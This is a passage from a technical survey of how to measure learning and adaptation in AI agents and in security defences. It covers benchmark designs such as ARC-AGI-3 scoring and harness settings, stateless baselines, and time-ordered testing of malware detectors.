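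The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, with 12 hours for each. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, kept nothing between them, and was scored on its best attempt. The continuous run averaged 43.0 out of 100, and the restarts averaged 36.1. Repeated attempts alone therefore achieved most of the continuous run's score, and experience added 6.9 points.

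Some of those 6.9 points may not come from learning. The continuous agent also kept its half-finished work, and some jobs may take longer than two hours. On those jobs, an agent that learned nothing but could continue writing the same program would still beat one that had to start again. Restarting the agent with its files but without its conversation would help separate these effects, although the files might also contain notes.

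*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. This estimate is based on the points models gained in the two hours after their first attempts, on 18 tasks where those first attempts scored about the same. Matching the first attempts removes some of the advantage of prior knowledge, but a more capable model can still make better second and third attempts without using anything from the first. The 18-task comparison has no restart control, so its "learning speed" includes improvement from any cause.

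### Cold and experienced attempts at the same puzzle

A tester can also keep the final test the same and vary what comes before it. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with mystery stories. The agent has up to 20 questions to work out what happened, and earns up to 100 points for explaining it completely and using few questions. It either starts with the test story (the *cold* version) or first goes through six other stories and sees their solutions (the *experienced* version). Seven stories, four languages and three repeats give up to 84 pairs of attempts per model, some of which produced no usable result.

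| Model | Cold score | Score after six stories | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.62 | 44.42 | +2.80 | −2.55 to +9.76 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.49 | 37.06 | +12.57 | +7.42 to +20.00 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.21 | 36.29 | +4.08 | −0.84 to +9.75 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.40 | 15.33 | +5.93 | −1.33 to +14.26 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.38 | 18.54 | −3.84 | −22.45 to +4.34 |

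Gemini, the best solver, improved little. Qwen improved most but still finished behind Gemini, and only Qwen's gain is clearly above zero. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only seven stories, and translations of the same story don't count as new ones.

In a second part of *AHABENCH*, the agent attempts a computation, receives teaching, and then gets the same kind of problem with new inputs. When the teaching included the answer, an explanation and working code, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems and GPT-5.4 solved 78%. When it included only the answer, they solved 6% and 34%, respectively. Adapting someone else's code is useful, but it is a much easier form of learning than working out the method. A report of a gain therefore needs to describe what the system was given to learn from.

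### When there is no erased run

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on longer professional work, but without a stateless comparison. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent maintains an old processor design by listing the bug fixes that affect it, diagnosing a faulty counter, adapting the fixes, checking the security of the result and writing a notice for customers. Later levels draw on work and lessons from earlier ones, and the agent keeps its memory from task to task.

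Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best of the 17 combinations of model and software. It passed 42.2% of all levels with one submission per level, and 47.7% in a separate run that allowed a second submission after feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 27.0% to 40.2%, and GPT-5.6-Sol from 27.8% to 33.2%. These increases combine the benefits of feedback and of having another try. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring the value of knowledge kept between tasks would require a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each task.

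The ladder also makes later failures look worse than they are. With one submission per level, Opus 5 passed the first level in 79% of tasks and all five in only 20%. Among tasks where it had passed the previous level, its pass rates for levels two to five were 62%, 76%, 67% and 80%. Most of the fall to 20% therefore comes from multiplying these rates together. The steady rates don't prove that experience helped, because the tasks that remain at level five are those on which the agent was already doing well. A stateless agent given the required files at each level would be a fairer comparison.

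A tester can skip the separate erased run if the order of the items is random and the sequence is repeated often enough, because the first item then serves as the baseline. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025) had models recommend ten products, each from a different category, in turn to the same simulated customer. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 improved as they asked questions about one product, but across 40 repetitions they were no better at the tenth recommendation than at the first.

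A flat result like this might mean that there was nothing to learn. To check, Yang and colleagues ran each recommendation five times with GPT-5.4, hand-picked a run with good questions, and used it as the starting point for the next product. The recommendations then improved over the ten products, and the number of questions fell. Picking good runs should help at every step, so it does not easily explain a steady improvement. The customer's answers evidently contained reusable information that the models failed to collect or use when no one selected the runs.

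### What counts as erased

An agent's experience may be stored in its conversation, notes, files, model weights or the environment it has altered. In the sales task of *Continual Learning Bench*, for example, agents can save code and even trained forecasting models to use in later years. If a tester cleared the conversation but left these files in place, the "stateless" agent would keep much of the experience it was supposed to lack, and the measured gain from experience would be too small.

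Both runs share what the model learned in its original training, so the comparison does not require removing that knowledge, which would mean replacing the model. The knowledge distorts the result only if the model has already learned from leaked test material what it was supposed to discover. In that case, the stateless score is too high and the gain is again too small.

For a safeguard that changes through retraining, the version without the experience is an older copy, such as Sangfor's March filter. A security team has no such copy, because its members cannot forget last year's incidents for a test. An organisation can at most compare teams with different experience, but the results would also reflect differences in ability, which a stateless run removes.

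### Ceilings and weak baselines

Normalised gain becomes unstable when the starting score is near the maximum. A system that goes from 0.95 to 0.97 has closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score of 1, but if the measured improvement could be off by 0.02 either way, the true normalised gain could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Normalised gain also has no lower limit, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as −200% and could dominate an average over several tasks.

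The maximum also has to be achievable. In the database task, a score of 1 requires the agent to answer all 40 questions without any queries, which is hardly possible when the answers are in the database. If every question needs at least one query, the achievable maximum is 14 ÷ 15, or about 0.93, and Claude Code's normalised gain on this task would then be 48% instead of 44%. The poker task has a more realistic maximum, which Asawa and colleagues estimated by simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards.

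A poor stateless score can make a system look like a good learner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems on the disease task, 0.795, but also the lowest stateful score, −0.784. Predicting the study's average chance of survival for every group of patients would have scored higher. The gain was large only because the system's stateless score was even lower, −1.579. *Continual Learning Bench* limits this problem by also reporting every system's reward relative to one fixed baseline, the stateless score of GPT-5.4. On that measure, averaged over all six tasks, Sonnet with the notepad scored 3.5%, compared with 22.3% for Sonnet with full history.

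Chance can affect the baseline as well. *Continual Learning Bench* averages most stateful results over five runs but runs each stateless baseline only once per task, and its margins of error reflect only the variation between the stateful runs. A single unlucky baseline run could produce an apparent gain. Repeating the baseline as often as the stateful run would avoid this but take more compute.

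The two runs must also receive the same help. In the mystery stories, the agent gets hints for the first six stories and none for the last. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored an average of 50.1 points above its cold scores while it had hints, but only 12.6 points above them without hints. Cheng and colleagues call the 37.5-point difference the *withdrawal gap*. A tester who compared hinted attempts with cold ones would have reported about four times the gain that remained without hints.

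### New knowledge at the expense of old

The gain can also be negative, when experience makes a system perform worse. In the poker task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of the forced bet) over 120 hands when it played each hand without memory, but only 115 with a notepad. Notes about one opponent may have misled it about the next, although the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

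A positive gain can hide the same kind of damage if the test covers only new material. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this on facts from four Wikipedia snapshots taken between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers updated a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways. They then gave it one set of questions on facts that had changed between snapshots and another on facts that had stayed the same, and scored its answers to each set from 0 to 1.

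GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, was the best at taking in changed facts. Its score on them rose from 0.18 in the first period to 0.24 in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, a training method meant to keep the model close to its earlier self, had a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Only GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, improved on changed facts without a matching loss elsewhere, but it did badly at predicting share prices, a separate task with noisy feedback. Larger models may behave differently.

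A test of adaptation therefore needs some old cases on which the system's performance should not have changed. The poker task brings back two earlier opponents after the agent has faced others. If the agent plays worse against a returning opponent than before, it has forgotten something or confused one opponent with another. The equivalent for a safeguard is to rerun the old attacks and the harmless requests after every update, since a filter that blocks a new attack may have started to let an old one through.

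## Counting the experience needed to master something new

A gain in performance shows that experience helped a system, but not how much experience it needed. Suppose two agents each raise their success rate from 20% to 70%, one after five games and the other after five thousand. Their gains are equal, but only the first agent would be much use against a problem that changes every week. To tell the agents apart, a tester has to decide what counts as experience and then count it.

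### Chollet's definition

François Chollet tried to settle this in general terms in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His objection to most AI tests was that developers can buy skill at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score may reveal nothing about tasks for which they haven't prepared the system. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills:

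intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

The sum Σ runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill.

| Term | Meaning | Can a tester obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Value of reaching the required skill at this task | Yes, the tester chooses it |
| θ | Skill level that counts as solving the task | Yes, the tester chooses it |
| p(C) | Probability of a particular course of training | Only in simple cases |
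| GD (generalisation difficulty) | Share of the solution that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest program that fits the training examples supplies | No |
| P (priors) | Share of the solution already present in the system at the start | No |
| E (experience) | New and relevant information received in training, relative to the length of the solution | No |

GD, P and E all depend on the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long and the system's starting state supplies 400 of them, so P is 0.4. Training provides another 200 relevant bits, which the system absorbs at once, so E is 0.2. If the starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples leave 300 bits unexplained, GD is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.5. A slower learner that needs to see the same 200 bits three times to absorb them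 has an E of 0.6, and its ratio falls to 0.3. Repetition doesn't raise the fast learner's E, because information it already has no longer counts as new.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (GD) with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. GD is high when a solution that works on new cases has to differ a lot from the simplest rule that worked in training.

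No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program. Someone who finds a 1,000-bit solution knows that the shortest is no longer than that. To rule out a shorter one, they would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and some may keep running with no way to tell whether they will ever stop. So nobody can compute GD, P or E exactly. Even a rough estimate of P is difficult for a large language model, because its developers don't know how much of the solution to a given task is already in its weights.

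*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency. Chollet doesn't claim that it does. The objection also matters little here, since efficient learning of new skills is what a test of adaptation should measure.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, avoids the uncomputable terms by trying to hold priors equal, making every task unfamiliar and counting experience in a simple unit. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games, 25 public and the rest private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level serves as a tutorial, and later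 levels combine what the player has learned so far.

The designers equalise priors by using only ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, simple geometry and physics, and agents with goals. They leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They keep the games unfamiliar by checking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This check applies Chollet's program lengths to real programs instead of the shortest possible ones. It is also a rough version of the measure of task distance that Bieger and colleagues found missing in 2016.

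Experience is the number of moves a player makes the first time they play a game. Thinking between moves doesn't count. Ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions, at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten solved all of it. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by their number of moves and used the middle person's count as the human baseline.

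This baseline is stricter than it sounds, because people who failed to finish a level don't affect it. If five of the ten finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 50 and 90 moves, the baseline is 30, and the person who took 50 moves scores 36%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the games" therefore means that some people solved each game, and a score of 100% is far above a typical person's score.

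### Relative human action efficiency

The benchmark's score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. With h for the human baseline on a level and a for the number of moves the system took, the three steps are:

level score = (h ÷ a)², with an upper limit

game score = Σ (l × score on level l) ÷ Σ l, but no more than the weighted share of levels completed

total score = average of all game scores

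Squaring the ratio of baseline moves to the system's moves penalises wasted moves more heavily, so a system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, since the first level is easy enough to solve by luck. Testers stop a system that reaches five times the human number of moves, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

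The upper limit keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score, but *ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about where the limit applies. The printed formula, min(1.15, h ÷ a)², limits the ratio before squaring, so a level can score up to 132%. The text says level scores range from 0% to 115%, which puts the limit after squaring. Another passage describes a limit of 1.15 on "efficiency", which fits the formula better.

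A made-up game with five levels shows that this can matter:

| Level | Human baseline | System's moves | Score with limit after squaring (%) | Score with limit before squaring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 115 | 132.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 115 | 132.25 |

The weights add up to 15. With the limit after squaring, the game score is (1 × 25 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 115 + 4 × 64 + 5 × 115) ÷ 15 = 93.4%. With the limit before squaring, it is 102.6%, which the cap on the game score reduces to 100%. The printed formula therefore gives the system a perfect score, even though it took twice as many moves as the human baseline on level 1 and 25% more on level 4. The ambiguity hardly affects weak systems, which rarely beat the human baseline, but it could change scores by several points near the top of the scale, where the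 newest models are.

If the system had failed on level 5, its score would have been 55.1%, with the limit applied after squaring. If it instead kept its 93.4% on the original game and completed only the first two levels of a second five-level game, at exactly the human pace, it would score 3 ÷ 15 = 20% on the second game. Its total for both games would be (93.4 + 20) ÷ 2 = 56.7%.

### From below 1% to 100%

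At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Scores rose quickly from the summer on:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup (%) | With the provider's memory settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
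| November and December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on 18 November. The other late figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which covers the results the foundation released on 4 December.

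Those results also covered ARC Prize 2026, a competition for systems built specifically for the benchmark. Entrants in its ARC-AGI-3 track run open models offline, with nine hours on a single graphics card. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The top score in a second track, on the static grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, was 91.25%. A year earlier it was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

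Competition entries show how a system can learn a game without retraining. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test their guesses about the rules with short runs of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when older parts of the conversation drop out. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many small design and training choices rather than any single one. Hand-crafted tools can hurt performance, as Tufa Labs found with its prize-winning entry in an earlier round, according to ARC Prize.

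### The model or the model with its harness

The gap between the two score columns comes from the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to compare models with a person who walks into the test centre unprepared. It argued that scores from a harness built for these games would mainly measure the ingenuity of the harness's builders.

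*ARC-AGI-3* supports this with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games but not others.

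ARC Prize's conclusion that the models had no trouble reading the screen is less certain. It rests on a score of 97.1% achieved through the same interface, which gives models the grid as text, whereas people see coloured pictures. That score shows that a model can read some games as text, but trouble reading the grid could still make it use extra moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on the benchmark.

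In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, which meant the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. OpenAI switched to two settings that its own products already use. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

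This is a strong objection to a test of learning. Erasing a system's reasoning after each move takes away part of its experience, much as a stateless run does, and the test then penalises the system for failing to build on that experience. But the 38.3% score comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% appears to be the official private score. If so, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares scores from different sets of games. OpenAI also reports only the combined effect of the two settings.

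Chollet replied that harnesses that include knowledge of the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He conceded that different settings for different providers could make comparisons unequal, but accepted this as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, even the standard scores were not strictly comparable.

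Since September, ARC Prize has published two scores. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its reasoning, and the software compacts long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At high effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The adapter therefore raised the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The widely quoted pair of 62.7% and 99.9% combines the Standard score at maximum effort with the adapter score at high effort.

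Much of the improvement must come from the newer model, because the adapter contains no hints about the games and similar settings had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on easier ones. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in attributing the higher score to the software, although the software did contribute to the 99.9%. The higher figure is more relevant to a customer who uses the model with these settings, because it describes the system they will run. The lower one shows how well the model learns when it keeps only its own notes.

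The choice of harness can also change which model looks best. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. With adapters, GPT and Gemini score almost the same, both near the maximum, but Faisal gives no score with adapters for Claude.

### Charging for human configuration

ARC Prize excludes systems with too much human help. A tester could instead admit them and subtract something for the help. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes an *adaptivity index*:

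α = (1 − h ÷ h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings people must choose for the system per task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. Kriuk defines settings broadly, including the choice of a prompt template.

Suppose a hand-tuned specialist needs 20 settings per game and scores 100%. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, with the Standard harness and no extra settings, has an index of 0.627. With the adapter, its index is (1 − 2 ÷ 20) × 0.986 = 0.89 if retained reasoning and compaction count as two settings. The index would fall below the Standard harness's only if the adapter counted as eight or more settings. A game-specific harness like Duke's would presumably count as many more, though someone would still have to decide how many settings a hand-written strategy contains.

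That decision is the main weakness of the index, since a simple switch and a page of instructions could each count as one setting. Kriuk also offers a version that weights settings by importance, but people must choose the weights too, and this version omits performance from the formula. Kriuk calls the index crude and concedes that developers could game it by moving human choices into training. For example, a model trained on thousands of similar games would need no settings and get full credit. Chollet's formula would count that training against the model under P, but no one can compute it.

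### What a count of moves leaves out

*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computing power and risk as resources that an intelligent system might save, and measures them all by the number of moves. This count is a reasonable proxy for data and risk, because every move reveals something and may lose the game, but a poor one for time and computing power, because a system may think for as long as it likes before each move.

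Researchers who study coding agents on these games therefore report resource use separately. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) both give a weighted count of tokens, the units of text that models process, alongside the RHAE score. The first also warns that actual charges were about five times its projection. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task, but cost doesn't affect the score.

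GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if that covers one pass through the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to about $18 to $21 per solved game. The model used fewer moves than most people but, by this estimate, cost about 17 times as much. A score based only on moves would not show that difference, though it will probably change soon because such prices fall quickly.

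Fewer moves can also mean lower costs. With the Standard harness, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished games with fewer calls. Ranking one model's settings by moves may therefore give the same order as ranking them by cost, even if the two measures would rank a model and a person differently.

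The count also combines the moves spent learning what to do with the moves needed to do it. Suppose a level takes 30 moves for someone who already knows the solution. The human baseline is 40 and the system takes 50, so its level score is 64%. But the human spent 10 moves finding out what to do, and the system spent 20. On long levels, the unavoidable moves hide much of this difference in learning. ARC Prize already estimates the shortest solution for each game, so it could report the extra moves separately. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests also looking at the course of play, since records of human games can show where a player failed and changed strategy.

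The benchmark leaves out two parts of adaptation. It cannot measure detection delay, because a player always knows that the game is new. It also does not measure recovery from a sudden rule change, because ARC Prize built the games with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics. A high score shows that a system can work out hidden rules quickly when it knows that it has to.

### A test that lasted six months

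ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, was useful for about five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, although its designers had designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and different from them. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not artificial general intelligence.

The scores alone don't show how much of this rise carries over to other kinds of problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, finds the result impressive and considers the robustness of the new ability the key open question. Developers may also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize believes something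 like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether by accident or on purpose. It tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but an outside tester can't see everything that went into a commercial model's training.

The scoring method can outlast the current games, since designers can always write new ones and recruit ten more people to play each. But it can't distinguish between systems that are well above the human baseline, because no game score can exceed 100%. With provider adapters, the best models have reached that point. On the Standard harness, which restricts memory, the leader still has 19 points to gain, so for now that version is more informative for comparing models. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, so its scores may not be comparable with current ones.

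## Testing defences on threats they have not seen

ARC Prize can create unfamiliar games by writing new ones and keeping them private. Testers of a malware detector or a chatbot's safeguard also need unfamiliar material, but it has to resemble what real attackers will do. They can withhold a whole family of attacks from training and then test the defence on that family. They can also train the defence on data up to a certain date and test it on threats that appeared later. A third option is to let people or programs attack the defence and adapt to what it blocks.

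Most of these tests freeze the defence, so they measure robustness or, over a longer period, *decay*, a fixed defence's loss of performance as threats change. The same designs measure adaptation only if the defence is allowed to update during the test.

### Withholding a family of attacks

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a tester withholds individual programs at random, others from the same families stay in the training data, and the detector can recognise the withheld programs by resemblance. The tester therefore has to withhold whole families.

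In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files over 64 weeks. They trained a detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12, when 75 sizeable malware families appeared for the first time. On the full test set, the detector scored 0.997 out of 1 on a measure that rewards finding malware without raising false alarms. It scored 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had initially missed.

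These figures exaggerate the difference, because the measure depends on how rare malware is in the test. The full test set contained 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files, while the test on new families used the same harmless files but only 2,709 malicious ones. At one setting, the detector caught 94.5% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, so 99% of its alarms on the full set were correct. If it caught the new families equally well, only 46% of its alarms would be correct, because there is less malware to find. The detector did perform worse on the files that antivirus products had missed, even on a measure that does not depend on how rare malware is. The chance that it rates a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one was 0.3% on the full set and 4.6% on the missed files.

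Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, applied the same idea to attacks on a simulated cloud provider. Canale wrote 16 attack types before tuning the detection rules and 10 afterwards. The complete system found 61% of attacks in three simulated worlds and 57% in three new ones, but only 17% of attacks of types held out from tuning. Detection therefore fell only slightly in new worlds, but by about 40 percentage points on new types of attack. The later types may also be harder to detect, and a simulation with complete logs makes any detector look better than it is.

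A test that withholds only attacks from training would miss a detector's failures on unfamiliar harmless programs. Canale tested MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes, on harmless programs built with software tools absent from its training data. MalConv marked 29.9% of them for further inspection, compared with 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools.

### The gap between known and new attacks

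The result of such a test can be expressed as a gap:

known-versus-new gap = attack success rate on new attacks − attack success rate on known attacks

Canale's system missed 43% of attacks in the fresh worlds and 83% of attacks of held-out types, a gap of 40 points. Reports should give both rates as well as the gap, because a poor defence can have a small gap. A defence that misses 60% of known attacks and 65% of new ones has a gap of only 5 points, but it is worse against both than a defence that misses 5% and 25%, a gap of 20 points.

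False alarm rates also have to be comparable, because a safeguard that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and no gap. Canale therefore compares detectors by the share of attacks they find within ten false alarms a day. Simple signature rules found 73% of attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when limited to 100 a day.

The gap may still reflect both how unfamiliar the withheld family is and how hard it is to stop. To separate the two effects, the tester can train a second copy of the defence with examples of that family and test both copies on the same attacks. Suppose known families get past the defence 10% of the time and the withheld family 50%, a gap of 40 points. If the withheld family still gets past the second copy 35% of the time, 15 of those points come from unfamiliarity and the other 25 from the family being harder to stop. This comparison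 follows the same logic as the stateless run, but it requires an extra round of training for each family.

### How random splits let the future in

Testing in date order comes closer than withholding a family to the conditions a defence meets after installation, and it doesn't require anyone to define the families. Even so, malware researchers have often used *ten-fold cross-validation*, in which they divide all their data into ten random parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.

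Suppose a malware family with 100 variants first appears in June 2016. A random split puts about 90 of them in the training data and 10 in the test set, and the detector recognises those 10 because they resemble the variants it was trained on. A detector installed in January 2016 would have been trained on none of them.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. In cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and MaMaDroid had 0.83. When the researchers trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, Drebin's score was 0.58 and MaMaDroid's was 0.32.

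*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that the higher figures are valid as estimates of how well a detector would do if nothing changed. The review adds that a dataset collected at a single moment cannot show change, however the tester splits it.

### Three constraints on a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

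1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious samples must come from the same time. If the malware is from 2014 and the harmless apps are from 2016, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share the detector will meet in use, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

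The third condition has a large effect on F1. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps with 10% malware, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so its F1 is 0.71. With 90% malware, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so its F1 is 0.89.

MaMaDroid scored 0.32 in the realistic test, but 0.96 when 90% of both the training and test apps were malware, even though the test was still in date order. A program that flagged every app in the second test would have scored 0.95.

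### The area under time

To summarise decay, Pendlebury and colleagues divide the test into N equal periods and calculate the *area under time*, or AUT:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂) ÷ 2 + (f₂ + f₃) ÷ 2 + … + (f₍N₋₁₎ + f₍N₎) ÷ 2] ÷ (N − 1)

Here f₁ is the score in the first period, f₂ the score in the second, and so on. The result is an average that gives the first and last periods half as much weight as the others. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *DRMD* (2025), which trains malware detectors by reinforcement learning.

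Suppose detectors A and B both score 0.90 on a random split, while C scores 0.82. None of them updates during five quarters of use:

| Detector | Random split | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | AUT | Trend per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.59 | −0.125 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

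For A, the calculation is (0.86 + 0.82 + 0.78 + 0.74) ÷ 4 = 0.80. The random split does not show that A will hold up much better than B, and a test that ended after the first quarter would rank B above A. AUT distinguishes A from B but gives A and C the same score, although A is getting worse and C is not. The last column shows this difference using the median of the slopes between all pairs of periods, a measure from *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025).

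In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the original study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) compared two real detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same information about each app. Drebin and DeepDrebin scored 0.85 and 0.84 respectively in cross-validation, and their AUT over the next four years was 0.50 and 0.49. Drebin was ahead in the first year (0.72 against 0.69), DeepDrebin in the second (0.55 against 0.51), and Drebin again in the last two. The original study covered only two years and found the neural network more robust, but Kan and colleagues report that this advantage did not hold over the longer period.

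Meeting all three constraints does not make two tests comparable either. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two Android datasets that satisfy the constraints and cover the same years. All five scored consistently higher on the dataset whose creators had counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it. The threshold for the other was four, so the first may contain more obvious malware. The datasets also differed in how much of the later malware was new. *Family overlap*, the share of test malware whose family was already in the training data, declined steadily in one dataset and showed no clear trend in the other.

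Any result from training on older data and testing on newer data should be reported with the overlap in malware families between the two sets, because a later attack isn't necessarily new. Old malware keeps circulating, and *EMBER2024*'s detector scored 0.997 on files up to 12 weeks newer than its training data.

### Twelve years of Android malware

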